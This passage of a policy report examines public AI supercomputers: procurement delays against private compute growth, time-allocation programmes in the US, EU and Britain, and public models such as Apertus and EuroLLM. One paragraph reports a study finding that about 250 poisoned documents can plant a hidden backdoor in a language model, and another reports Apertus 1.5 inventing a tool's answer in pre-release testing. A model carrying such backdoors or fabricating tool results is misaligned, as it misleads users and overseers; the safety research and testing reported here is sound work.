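Some planned machines would narrow the gap. Argonne's Solstice would equal about 250,000 H100s, or nearly a quarter of Colossus 2. An EU gigafactory would equal about 100,000, or 9% of Colossus 2. But governments would have to share both with companies.

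### What a delay costs

Suppose a government orders a machine that would match the world's largest site today, and it opens m months later with the design unchanged. The largest site has meanwhile doubled every seven months, so it is now 2^(m/7) times as large as the new machine.

That is 3.3 after one year, 11 after two and 116 after four. The table also gives the range from Epoch AI's simulations. The last column assumes the contract fixes the budget instead of the design, so the buyer gets the newest chips available at delivery. The yearly 49% gain in performance per dollar then recovers part of the loss.

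| Time from order to opening | Fixed design | Range | Fixed budget, newest chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.3 | 2.3–5.1 | 2.2 |
| Two years | 11 | 5.3–26 | 4.9 |
| Four years | 116 | 28–677 | 24 |

So over two years, a contract that lets the buyer switch to newer chips is worth about as much as opening the machine eight months earlier. American laboratories usually order chips that haven't been made yet, which also avoids a dated design, but only if the chips arrive on time.

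Isambard-AI allows a rough test of the formula, because its design barely changed during a year's delay. The largest site was about 15 times its size in the summer of 2024, when it was due to open, and 55 times its size in August 2025, when it did. The ratio therefore grew by a factor of 3.7 during the delay, slightly more than the formula predicts. It has grown by another factor of 3.7 since the opening.

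The formula assumes that the largest site keeps growing at the same rate, and over long periods this assumption will probably be the first to fail. The four-year figure extends a trend that covers less than two years. Starting from Colossus 2, it implies a site with 129 million H100-equivalents in late 2030, more than seven times the world's present capacity. Pilz and colleagues' own projection for June 2030 is only 20 million.

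Electricity is the most likely limit on growth. The power needed by the largest single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI. Computing capacity has grown faster because chips have become more efficient. At that rate, the largest site would go from one gigawatt today to 28 gigawatts in four years, about two and a half times New York City's peak demand. Investors could also lose patience well before then.

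Growth is likely to pause even in the near future. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. A machine ordered in July 2026 and opened a year later would then lose almost no ground to the largest site, whereas the formula predicts it would fall behind by a factor of 3.3. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. That would be 3.3 times Colossus 2 after 18 months, not the 5.9 times the formula predicts.

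The formula could also understate the loss, because companies can link several sites for one training run. They rarely do so yet, but when they do, a company's total capacity matters more than its largest building. OpenAI's total capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025.

A machine that arrives late still provides the computing capacity its buyer ordered. The growth of Colossus 2 makes no difference to a biologist who needs 100 GPUs. The delay matters much more to a government that wants to train models to compete with the newest private ones.

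### Two earlier contests

Japan's Fifth Generation project shows the risk of fixing a design too early. In 1982 the country's trade ministry began a ten-year programme to build computers that would use formal logic to reason from stored knowledge. The early plans also included understanding speech and translating languages. Researchers from Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and other companies worked together at a new institute. The work cost about ¥54 billion (roughly $400 million).

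The institute built machines with hundreds of processors that ran logic programs in parallel. But by 1992, ordinary workstations had become fast enough to run similar programs much more cheaply. Few customers wanted special hardware with its own programming language, and the ministry gave the software away.

A government that bought Nvidia chips today would avoid most of this problem, because it would get the same improvements as everyone else. It would face the problem again if it insisted on a home-grown processor. The Japanese planners also expected AI to advance through logic, but most later progress came from systems that learn from data. Faster purchasing would not have corrected that mistake.

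The race to sequence the human genome went much better for the public side. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced the company that became Celera and said it would finish within three years, about four years ahead of the public project. Within days, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that paid for part of the public work, promised more money. The public laboratories set an earlier date for their draft and bought many of the same new sequencing machines Celera used, which Celera's sister company sold to both sides. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000.

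Celera had some advantage in the race because the public laboratories posted their data within a day and Celera used it. But this openness also made the public version valuable. Celera restricted access to its own data for several years, and the economist Heidi Williams later found that genes Celera sequenced first attracted 20–30% less research and product development, even after their sequences became freely available.

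The genome project's public laboratories could change their plans quickly because they used equipment anyone could buy. They also had more money than Celera, which planned to spend only a few hundred million dollars. In AI, companies have far more money than public laboratories, so the genome project is a better argument for open results than for expecting a government to catch up.

### Whether a public machine needs to lead

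Lockwood thinks government cannot catch up with the AI industry, and his main evidence is how slowly the national laboratories buy computers. The delay formula supports him, since it shows that a purchase that takes five years would probably leave any fixed design far behind, even if industry grew much more slowly than it has.

But slow purchasing explains only part of the gap. Bristol bought its machine quickly by public standards. Even if it had arrived on time, it would have been one-fifteenth the size of the largest private site, because ministers had not paid for a bigger one. A rich government could close that gap in a single budget, so Lockwood's conclusion is too strong for any one machine. The conclusion is much harder to dispute over a decade, because the government would have to make the same decision repeatedly, spending more each time.

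Supporters of public AI reply that the public baseline Sanders and Schneier want doesn't have to lead the field, because a decent model that is free, open and reliable could be good enough for many purposes. A tax office doesn't need a model that can prove theorems to translate its letters. Fixed tasks like this get easier for the government to handle, since the computing they require gets cheaper every year.

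The reply is weaker if people's expectations rise with the best commercial models. The public model would then have to stay within, say, two years of the frontier. Today that would take a machine with about 103,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly one EU gigafactory, which governments could afford. But the machine's computing power would have to grow 3.3-fold each year to stay two years behind. Even if chip performance per dollar improved by 49% a year, hardware spending would have to more than double annually, growing as fast as spending at the frontier, though from a lower level.

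A machine of that size might be enough to train a leading model, at least for now. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025, the largest company machines were consistently about ten times as powerful as the biggest training runs required. Companies used the remaining capacity for experiments, other models and serving customers. So a public laboratory could attempt a frontier-size run on a machine a tenth the size of the largest company machine, if it gave up nearly all its other work for months.

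That margin may be disappearing. In November 2025 Epoch AI calculated that, on current trends, the largest training run two years later could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as it now expects the largest site to have by then. The public laboratory would also have fewer chances to experiment before its training run, so its model would probably be worse even with the same amount of training.

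Lockwood is therefore probably right that governments won't match the leading companies, unless the companies' investment collapses or governments begin to spend on a wartime scale. The case for a public baseline depends on how many users would be content with an older model, which hardware figures don't show. A government could find out fairly cheaply by offering an older model to its own departments and counting how many stop paying for a commercial service.

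## Who gets time on public machines

For most users of public supercomputers, getting any time at all is a bigger problem than falling behind industry. Applicants have to compete for time because they ask for about twice as much as the largest American laboratories can give.

### One application to INCITE

Gaute Hagen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory calculates the structure of atomic nuclei from first principles. For 2026, INCITE (2026) awarded his new project a million node-hours on Frontier, 1.2 million on Aurora and 200,000 on Polaris, Argonne's smaller machine. A node is one server, and each Frontier node holds four GPUs, so a node-hour there equals four GPU-hours.

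Researchers anywhere in the world, including those at companies, can apply to INCITE regardless of who funds their work. The requirement on scale is harder to meet, because applicants have to explain why a smaller computer would not be enough. INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* suggests that a project should use about a fifth or more of some major resource, such as the machine's processors or memory.

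The latest round opened on 8 April 2026 and closed on 15 June. A proposal contains a one-page summary, a narrative of up to 15 pages and a table that links each milestone to the node-hours it needs. The team must also measure how efficiently its software runs as it uses more nodes. A team that has never used the machine can ask the computing centre for a small starter grant to take these measurements.

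Staff at the two centres use these measurements to judge whether the software can make good use of the machine and whether the request is reasonable. Panels of outside scientists, one for each discipline, rate the research, and a data and AI panel sometimes gives a second opinion. The 2026 round had 109 reviewers (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026, *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*). A committee of the centres' managers then picks the winners, relying mainly on the panels' rankings, and the Department of Energy has to approve its choices.

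Researchers submitted 142 proposals for 2026, and 75 succeeded, including 19 of 20 renewals but only 56 of 122 new proposals. Reviewers judged 88% of all proposals, or about 125, good enough to deserve time, so around 50 good proposals got none. Rejected applicants can appeal against a procedural mistake but not against the reviewers' opinion of the science.

Winners may get less time than they asked for. Every participating institution must sign a user agreement before its researchers can log in. The centre gives each project a specialist who helps with the software. An award can last up to three years, but the team must apply for renewal each year.

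*Quarterly and Year-End Reporting*, a policy of Argonne's computing centre (ALCF), requires Hagen's team to report its progress every quarter. ALCF's *Pullback Policy* also allows the centre to take back up to half of the unused balance from an INCITE project that has used less than a third of its grant by 1 September. If Hagen's team had used only 30% of its Aurora time by then, it could have lost 420,000 of its remaining 840,000 node-hours. The centre makes a milder check on 1 May, and it discusses each case with the lead researcher before deciding. It has good reason to be strict, because idle supercomputer time cannot be saved for later.

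INCITE's calendar suits physicists better than AI developers. Applicants who met the June 2026 deadline will start work in February 2027, almost eight months later, while the largest private AI site has been doubling in size every seven months.

### How the American programmes divide their time

INCITE distributes up to 60% of the available time on Frontier and Aurora. Another 30% goes to the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC). The Department of Energy's computing research office runs ALCC and gives the department's own priorities more weight than INCITE does. The directors of the two centres control the last 10%.

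For 2026, INCITE applicants requested 82 million node-hours on Frontier and received 37 million, a ratio of about 2.2. The ratio was 1.8 on Aurora and 2.8 on Polaris, which has since left the programme. *INCITE Proposal Workshop* (Bykov, 2025) gives higher ratios for 2025: 2.4 on both Frontier and Aurora, and 6.2 on Polaris. Applicants requested more time on Aurora for 2026 than for 2025, but competition eased because INCITE had 29% more time to allocate there.

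These ratios are a rough guide to need. Some applicants probably ask for more time than they need because they expect their requests to be cut, while other researchers never apply because they expect to be rejected.

ALCC projects can also run for up to three years, and the programme gets between 10% and 30% of each machine, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). The programme also takes back unused time. In January 2025, a project that had used less than a tenth of its allocation stood to lose a quarter of the rest under ASCR's *Allocation Reduction Information*, though its leader could ask for an exemption.

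The directors accept requests all year. They award thousands of node-hours per grant, compared with hundreds of thousands or more from INCITE, and many grants go to teams preparing to apply for more time. The directors can also use this reserve to support strategic projects, which makes it the most flexible part of the system. But the reserve is only 10% of Frontier's available time, or about six million node-hours a year.

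The National Science Foundation's ACCESS programme allocates time on a group of mostly university-run machines, and larger requests require more paperwork. In the lowest of its four tiers, a researcher submits a short description and staff check it. In the highest, a panel reviews a full proposal. This reserves expert reviewers for requests large enough to justify their time. Successful applicants receive credits, which they exchange for time on the machine they prefer. ACCESS is open to machine learning and data science as well as traditional simulations.

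NAIRR has to find machines as well as users. Its pilot made its first 35 awards in May 2024, placing 27 projects on machines funded by the National Science Foundation and eight on Department of Energy systems. By the summer of 2025, the pilot had supported more than 400 research teams. The operations centre that the foundation announced in September 2026 should help more researchers get computing and other resources, according to Kelley (2026), in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. The centre can make applications much simpler, but it won't own the machines.

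### Faster routes in Europe and Britain

A European researcher may have two ways to get time on a EuroHPC machine. The host country distributes its share of the time under its own rules, and EuroHPC distributes the EU's share through Europe-wide competitions. Scientists apply to peer-reviewed calls, including one for projects that need an exceptionally large amount of time.

In 2025 EuroHPC added routes for AI companies, which often can't wait months for a panel's decision. The smallest offered up to 5,000 GPU-hours, first come, first served. The next offered up to 50,000, with a decision promised within days. Companies that wanted more had to go through an expert review, but a quicker one than scientists face. Start-ups and other small firms paid nothing.

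Britain's programme has similar aims. Alam (2025) presented a colleague's warning that rivals can overtake AI researchers who are waiting for computing time. The colleague said the wait should last days or weeks. Under the government's guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, newcomers can receive up to 10,000 GPU-hours and small companies up to 20,000, to use within three months. Neither route has a closing date.

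Larger requests go through a more unusual process, in which applicants review each other. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* invites researchers and companies to request between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI. Each applicant scores up to five other proposals, and anyone who misses the review deadline is disqualified. UKRI splits the applicants into pools so that nobody can improve their own ranking by marking down a rival.

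UKRI then sorts the proposals into three tiers. Proposals in the top tier get time first, and UKRI uses a partial lottery to choose among those in the middle tier, or among those in the top tier if there are too many. One argument for a lottery is that review panels probably can't rank a large number of good proposals precisely. INCITE's reviewers, for example, found nearly nine in ten proposals deserving.

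### What British users report

London Economics evaluated the set-up and early operation of Isambard-AI and Dawn, partly by surveying users. Universities used the machines most, and 43 of them ran 414 projects, according to Salmon. The great majority of respondents thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access. About two-fifths said access had led to new innovations, products or services.

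Users reported these benefits themselves, and those who hope for another free grant have a reason to overstate them. The two-fifths figure also doesn't show how many users could have done the same work on rented chips. It is better evidence that researchers value the service than that the service caused the innovations.

The evaluation found that the machines had enough capacity to meet demand in this early period. But the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*, published a year after Isambard-AI opened, reports that every call for access had been oversubscribed. Both can be true because each call offers a fixed number of hours, which can be oversubscribed while chips elsewhere in the machine are idle. The two accounts may also cover different months.

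London Economics saw early signs that capacity was getting tighter when Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund, began giving time to start-ups. In the scheme's first three months, more than 200 applicants asked for over 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI would supply 47.7 million GPU-hours if all its chips ran nonstop for a year.

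The government responded in June 2026 by doubling the start-ups' time. This adds no chips to Isambard-AI, so other users will get less time unless new machines make up the difference. A second machine, Zenith, already helps a little, as UKRI now offers 10,000-hour grants on either machine.

### Many users or one large run

Isambard-AI served about 1,000 projects in its first year. If it had run at full capacity throughout, the average project would have received 47,700 GPU-hours, enough to run five or six GPUs all year. Actual use varied widely. A Manchester team used about 380 GPU-hours to retrain a weather model to predict air pollution, running eight GPUs for two days. A University College London group building language models for Welsh, Cornish and other British languages has used more than half a million GPU-hours.

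A frontier model would need far more computing time than any of these projects. By Belfield's figures, a training run the size of GPT-4's would take about 18.5 million GPU-hours on H100s working at 40% of full speed, a typical rate for large runs.

| Use of Isambard-AI | GPU-hours each | Number that would fill a year |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer's grant | 10,000 | 4,772 |
| Average project in the first year | 47,700 at most | 1,000 |
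| Largest grant to a start-up | 1 million | 48 |
| Largest open-access grant | 1.4 million | 34 |
| Training run the size of GPT-4's | 18.5 million | 2.6 |

One such run would occupy the whole machine for more than four and a half months, displace about 390 average projects, and produce a model of the size that led the field in 2023. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre, told TechInformed that a latest-generation model "would take us a few weeks". But in four weeks Isambard-AI could do only about a fifth of the computing that went into GPT-4, so his estimate fits a much smaller model than the leading companies train.

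Peer review makes such a run unlikely even where the hardware could handle it. Each INCITE panel covers one discipline and has its own strong candidates, and the committee can trim large requests to leave time for more projects. INCITE expects awards of 500,000 to two million node-hours per machine and asks for a very explicit justification for anything larger. Two million node-hours would occupy all of Frontier for eight and a half days, and the average 2026 award there, 740,000 node-hours, would occupy it for about three days.

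Dividing machine time among many projects is usually a sensible way to spend public money. Nobody knows in advance which projects will succeed, and 390 modest projects are much less likely to all fail than one large one. But this approach works badly when a result depends on concentrating time on one project. A group with a tenth of the time it needs to train a frontier model can only produce a smaller, weaker model.

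The two kinds of use can share a machine to some extent. A training program saves its progress regularly, so the operator can pause it when others have urgent work. It can also use only half the chips, but a GPT-4-sized training run on Isambard-AI would then take more than nine months. A job that needs every chip can't start until all existing jobs finish, so part of the machine is idle while the last ones run.

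A government that wants to use a public machine both to train a national model and to support researchers should decide how to divide its time before buying it. If it waits until the machine is open, ministers who want the model will have to take time from hundreds of researchers who have already planned to use it.

### Rules for choosing among requests

Awarding time by scientific merit, the usual rule, favours experienced teams because they have earlier results to show and colleagues who can tune the software. INCITE compensates by setting aside 10% of its time for researchers within ten years of their doctorate. In 2026, 13 such projects received 16% of the time. Companies led only six of the 81 projects in 2025, going by Bykov's percentages, perhaps because few need a machine this large or want to explain their plans to outside reviewers.

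Ranking by public benefit would help hospitals, environmental researchers and speakers of small languages, whose work may be useful without being novel science. Britain already requires every project to aim at some benefit within the country. But if requests were ranked by benefit, applicants could easily exaggerate it. The developer of a general-purpose AI model could say the model will eventually help every hospital, and reviewers would have trouble comparing that claim with a small project that will probably help one.

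Safety researchers would benefit from a quota of their own, and many could manage with ordinary grants. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute used Isambard-AI to study whether an attacker could plant a hidden vulnerability in a language model through its training data. They found that roughly 250 malicious documents were enough, almost regardless of the model's size. A safety quota would take little time from other users if most of the work were on the scale of this study. It would be hard to police, because developers could describe a lot of ordinary AI research as safety work.

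A government can also rank requests by national priority, as Britain did for Isambard-AI's opening. The *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) gave university and other public researchers one week to apply, and only in fundamental AI, biosciences, materials, or defence and national security. This rule favours whatever ministers currently care about. It is also the rule most likely to give a whole machine to a single training run, because a minister can decide that without convincing a panel from every discipline. It works quickly in an emergency, as when American agencies and companies pooled computing time for COVID-19 research in March 2020, but in normal times it gives well-connected companies a reason to lobby.

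Start-ups that apply to Sovereign AI face a mixture of these rules. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists criteria that include strategic relevance to the UK, a path to growth, technical quality and a real need for computing time. A company that could easily rent its own chips should score badly on need.

Charging for time would be the simplest rule to administer, and it would discourage padded requests. At 2025 cloud prices of $2–4 per GPU-hour, a GPT-4-sized run would cost $37–74 million, more than most university groups could afford. Large companies could pay that, but they can also go to a commercial provider, so selling public time to the highest bidder would do little to widen access. INCITE charges only users who want to keep their results private. They pay the full cost and still have to pass peer review.

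### What users must agree to

INCITE winners may use their time only for the work they proposed, and they are expected to acknowledge the programme in their publications. Federal rules also keep personal data, classified material and information about developing weapons of mass destruction off the machines. The ban on personal data rules out some medical AI. Isambard-AI's operators do allow work on sensitive NHS patient data, which helped attract Prima Mente, a company developing a blood test for dementia.

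British users must do their work in the UK, comply with subsidy law and explain how they will handle ethical problems. The government can also pause their access to Isambard-AI when it needs the machine for something urgent, so it already has the legal means to clear the machine for one large run.

Start-ups give the state something more valuable, an option to invest in them. *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Cosine, a London company that makes AI coding tools, received 500,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, and that the Sovereign AI fund got an option to invest in Cosine's next funding round. At commercial prices, this time would cost $1–2 million. The first six companies to receive time all work in fields the government considers strategic, such as engineering biology and national security. Computer Weekly reports that the fund agreed investment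 options alongside the computing time. If these companies do well, the public could share in the profits, which an ordinary research grant rarely allows. The fund would also have a financial reason to keep giving them time.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats public computing as a commons, a resource that many people share and each user partly depletes. It draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed well for generations. These communities tended to have clear rules about who could use the resource, people who monitored its use, and heavier penalties for worse offences.

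The American laboratories come close to this description. They know who their users are, they require regular reports, and Argonne takes back more time from projects that fall further behind. At Oak Ridge, a 2013 version of OLCF's *Project Reporting Policy* also set escalating penalties, suspending a project's jobs when a report was one month late and blocking its users from logging in after three months.

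Ostrom also found that lasting arrangements let most users help change the rules. INCITE's users can't do that, and Britain's applicants judge each other's proposals but do not write the criteria.

Most of this enforcement concerns whether people use their time and report on it. A computing centre can count node-hours automatically, but somebody has to examine the code and data to find out whether a job is training the model described in the proposal. These checks would matter much more if a government wanted to use these conditions to make AI safer.

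## The AI models trained on public machines

Most projects on public supercomputers use AI as a tool or train small models. A few teams have won enough computing time to train a large language model from scratch. Their models have been unusually open and cover many languages, but each has been well behind the best company models at the time.

### Public language models since 2022

The first large AI model trained on a public machine was BLOOM, which a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers released in July 2022. The AI company Hugging Face coordinated the work, and French research agencies gave the project time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. Training took nearly four months and about a million GPU-hours on 384 Nvidia A100 chips. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, and covered 46 human languages.

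By then Google had already announced PaLM, in April 2022, with three times as many parameters as BLOOM and more than twice as much training text. In March, less than three weeks after BLOOM's training run started, DeepMind had shown that most developers were making their models too big for the amount of text they used. Its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, trained on about four times as much text as BLOOM, beat much larger models.

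Later public models were smaller but trained on far more text. The table counts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The last column uses the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, except for the first Apertus, where it gives the developers' own estimate.

| Model | Public machine | Year | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
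| BLOOM | Jean Zay (France) | 2022 | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Poro | LUMI (Finland) | 2024 | 34 billion | 1 trillion | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| Lucie | Jean Zay | 2025 | 7 billion | 2.3 trillion | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| Apertus | Alps (Switzerland) | 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10^24 |
| EuroLLM-22B | MareNostrum 5 (Spain) | 2026 | 22.6 billion | 4 trillion | 5.4 × 10^23 |
| Apertus 1.5 | Alps | 2026 | 70 billion | 2 trillion more | 8 × 10^23 more |

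Even Apertus took only a third of the computing that Belfield estimates for GPT-4, which came out two and a half years earlier.

Lucie, a mainly French and English model, used about 575,000 GPU-hours over three months, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). That was about 5% of what the newest part of Jean Zay supplies in a year, so France had the capacity for a much longer run. The software company Linagora, which led the project, put a Lucie chatbot online in January 2025 and withdrew it within days, after its absurd answers spread on social media.

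*EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a model for all 24 official EU languages and 11 others. Its developers, a group of universities and companies, released the model, their web data and their code. The model scores 69% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Qwen3.5, a similar-sized model that the Chinese company Alibaba released the same year, scores 89.5%.

### Apertus and its rivals

The most ambitious public project is Apertus, which the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Training the larger one took about six million GPU-hours on up to 4,096 of the 10,752 Nvidia chips in the Alps supercomputer (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). The training text covers more than 1,800 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English. The team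 published the model, the code, and the means to rebuild the training data, whereas most "open" models from companies come without their data.

The larger Apertus scored 70% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3.3, which was nine months older and had the same number of parameters, scored 88%. Meta had also trained the underlying model on about 15 trillion tokens, so the two main runs took nearly the same amount of computing. Meta's model was already ahead, 76% to 65%, before the final tuning that teaches a model to answer users, and it gained more from that tuning. Llama also did better on a translated version of the test, so Apertus's attention to smaller languages doesn't explain the gap. The gap probably comes from Meta's better data, methods and tuning.

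The newest version came out in October 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how further training enabled the existing models to accept images and sound and to work through a problem before answering. The larger model's MMLU score rose to 76.5%, but Google's Gemma 4 scores 90.5% with less than half as many parameters. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, Apertus 1.5 solved 22% of the problems, while OLMo 3.1, a smaller model from an American nonprofit, solved 79%. OLMo's developers also publish their data, so openness alone doesn't explain Apertus's lower score.

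All these rivals are free to download, and the best closed models are stronger still. In a March 2026 essay, *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI*, Schneier and Sanders put Apertus "roughly a year or two behind" the major companies' models and call that enough for most uses. Their estimate is reasonable for general knowledge but looks generous for mathematics. The developers warn that they did not design Apertus 1.5 for use as an agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. The model can't yet use software tools in its reasoning mode, so it is poorly suited to one of the main ways people now use AI.

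### How long a training run takes

A simple formula gives the length of a training run:

time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × fraction of peak speed achieved)

Training the larger Apertus model on 15 trillion tokens needed 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 450 billion operations per token. Each of the 4,096 chips processed 723 tokens a second, which comes to 325 trillion operations a second, or about 33% of the chip's peak speed of 989 trillion. Together, the chips performed 1.33 × 10^18 operations a second. At that rate, the run would take 59 days.

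Hernández-Cano and colleagues think 90 days is more realistic, because crashes, restarts and loading the model take up time. The larger Apertus 1.5 ran at only 20–33% of peak speed, partly because CSCS limits the power each chip can draw.

Companies rarely publish how much compute their largest training runs use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that this compute grows by a factor of four to five a year, though it has little data on closed models after early 2025. Three years of such growth from GPT-4 gives 1.3–2.5 × 10^27 FLOP for a model released in early 2026. The next table uses 2 × 10^27 FLOP, about 300 times the compute used to train Apertus. Its peak speeds for JUPITER, Alps and LUMI come from *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026), and it assumes that one run has the whole machine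 and achieves 40% of peak speed.

| Machine | Run the size of Apertus | Frontier run |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (private) | 4 hours | 53 days |
| JUPITER | 8 days | 7 years |
| Alps | 18 days | 15 years |
| Isambard-AI | 36 days | 29 years |
| LUMI | 43 days | 35 years |

To finish the frontier run in 100 days, a government would need about 585,000 H100s in one place, nearly as many as six of the EU's planned gigafactories would hold. But several existing public machines could train another model like Apertus in less than two months if their owners excluded all other users during the run.

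### What a frontier developer has besides chips

The formula covers only the final run. Developers also need computing to test designs and data on smaller models, and to tune and check the trained model. Xu and colleagues logged about two million GPU-hours for the main training of both Apertus 1.5 models, but the whole project received nine million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI also used most of its research computing for experiments in 2024. OpenAI has far more computing power, though. About half of it went to research in 2025, and at the year-end level that half could supply nine million GPU-hours in about ten hours.

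Teams that use public machines also have to schedule their work around other users. During the work on Apertus 1.5, another project needed all of Alps for about two weeks, and the team trained its models at night and on weekends. The larger model's training run ended before it had used all the planned image and sound data, and that model does worse than the smaller one on several image tests.

Keeping thousands of chips working together takes skilled engineers, especially on a machine built for many kinds of science. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong while training the first Apertus. Other users' jobs slowed the shared storage, so the training speed kept changing. Some machines crashed because the newest Linux version CSCS had approved for Alps still contained a fault that programmers had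 fixed in 2022. At the largest scale, network congestion delayed the messages that coordinate the chips. Engineers from CSCS, Nvidia and HPE solved these problems one by one, and similar faults took less time to fix during the work on Apertus 1.5.

Data is another limit. The Apertus team uses only openly available material and leaves out websites that have asked AI companies not to copy them, including copies made before the request. Companies, by contrast, can buy licences and learn from their users' conversations. Collecting web data also put other scientists' work at risk. While the team was gathering images for Apertus 1.5, its software kept retrying sites on security blacklists, so internet providers blocked an address that other Alps users shared.

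Public developers fill some of the gap with the companies' open models. The EuroLLM team used Alibaba's Qwen models to write and mark mathematics exercises, and the Apertus team used one to filter its tuning data. Xu and colleagues report that Apertus 1.5 sometimes names another company as its maker, and they suspect that text written by other models is the cause.

Once trained, a popular model needs computers to answer its users all day, for as long as people want the service. OpenAI, which has around a billion users, used about half its computing power for this in 2025. Time on public machines mostly goes to research projects with an end date, so these machines are poorly suited to running such a service. Apertus therefore depends partly on outside hosts. In a September 2026 test of six services, replies of the same length took between 1.9 and 4.3 seconds.

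The companies also fund their next models with revenue from users. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI's president said the company would spend $50 billion on computing that year. At 2025 cloud prices, the main run for the larger Apertus would have cost $12–24 million. But a free model brings its developers no income even if it succeeds, so each new version needs another grant.

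### Staff and pay

Public employers struggle to match AI companies' pay. The highest salary on the US government's main civil service scale was $195,200 in 2025. The CERN for AI proposal by Juijn and colleagues budgets €500,000 a year for each employee, which would be generous for a public body. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that Altman was exaggerating offers for a few leadership jobs.

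Schneier and Sanders would nevertheless bring salaries into line with civil service pay if the government took over OpenAI and Anthropic. They see no reason for taxpayers to fund "outlandish" salaries, and accept that some employees would leave. Rival companies would probably offer less after the crash their plan assumes, but Google and Meta have other profitable businesses and could hire the best people from the two failed companies. The proposed pay rules are also stricter than those at the national laboratories they take as a model, whose contractors don't have to follow civil service pay.

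Apertus shows that a public project can attract capable people without company salaries, at least for a while. Only eight of the 17 people in the first version's core team are listed in the 1.5 report, two of them outside the core team. This turnover is normal at universities, where students graduate and researchers have short contracts. It spreads skills to other employers, which is one of the aims, but the project has to keep training newcomers. The supercomputing centre, CSCS, kept a much larger share of its people, with 11 of its 13 contributors to the first version also working on the second. A government that can't afford star researchers could still offer permanent jobs to the engineers who know the machine.

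### What public models have added

Companies produced more than 90% of the notable AI models that Stanford HAI tracked for 2025, according to Klosowski's *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (2026). This is strong evidence that companies lead the field, but the count leaves out much of what public machines produce. For example, *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026) describes training a model of the atmosphere on JUPITER and LUMI.

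Some teams produce training material for others to use. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) presents a trillion tokens of text translated across 36 languages, made with time on three EuroHPC machines. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) describes methods for preparing data to train agents. Companies also benefit. Hollmann, Hutter and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *TabPFN-3* that Prior Labs, a German start-up, had time on LUMI and MareNostrum 5 for a model that makes predictions from tables.

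Publishing everything also lets outsiders improve a model. The Apertus team releases saved versions from different points in training, so researchers can find when an unwanted behaviour first appeared. Fifteen organisations tested Apertus 1.5 before its release. One, OnPrem.ai, found that the larger model requested information from a software tool and then made up the tool's answer. The developers corrected the setting that caused this.

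The clearest advantage is in small languages. For Apertus 1.5, bilingual reviewers scored translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, without knowing which model had produced them. The smaller Apertus averaged 77 out of 100. EuroLLM-22B, which doesn't officially support Romansh, averaged 3.5, and a small model from the French company Mistral scored zero. The reviewers came from the developers' circle, but bias is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

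Apertus has no such lead on knowledge of Switzerland. On the developers' own test of Swiss facts, the larger version scores 70%, behind Llama 3.3 at 74% and Gemma 4 at 78%. Its strength is in languages that companies have neglected. Because the team publishes its Romansh training data, a company could catch up in that language cheaply, which would benefit Romansh speakers even though Apertus would lose its lead.

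## Whether public ownership would make AI development safer

AI development is safer when building and using advanced AI causes fewer and smaller harms. Harm might result if a developer releases a model before testing it properly or a hostile state steals one. Supporters of public ownership expect it to reduce such risks in four ways. A public developer would have less commercial reason to hurry, and the state could refuse or stop a dangerous training run. The state could also reserve computing time for safety research, and one joint project could replace several competing ones.

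Other hazardous work that governments have owned, especially nuclear energy, provides better evidence about the safety of public ownership than the language models trained on public machines. None of those models has been capable enough to do much damage, so they can't show whether public ownership would make AI development safer.

### Commercial pressure and political pressure

Belfield argues that competitors, shareholders and limited cash reserves push companies to release models quickly, and that companies don't bear all the consequences when something goes wrong. A publicly funded laboratory escapes most of this but can face other kinds of pressure.

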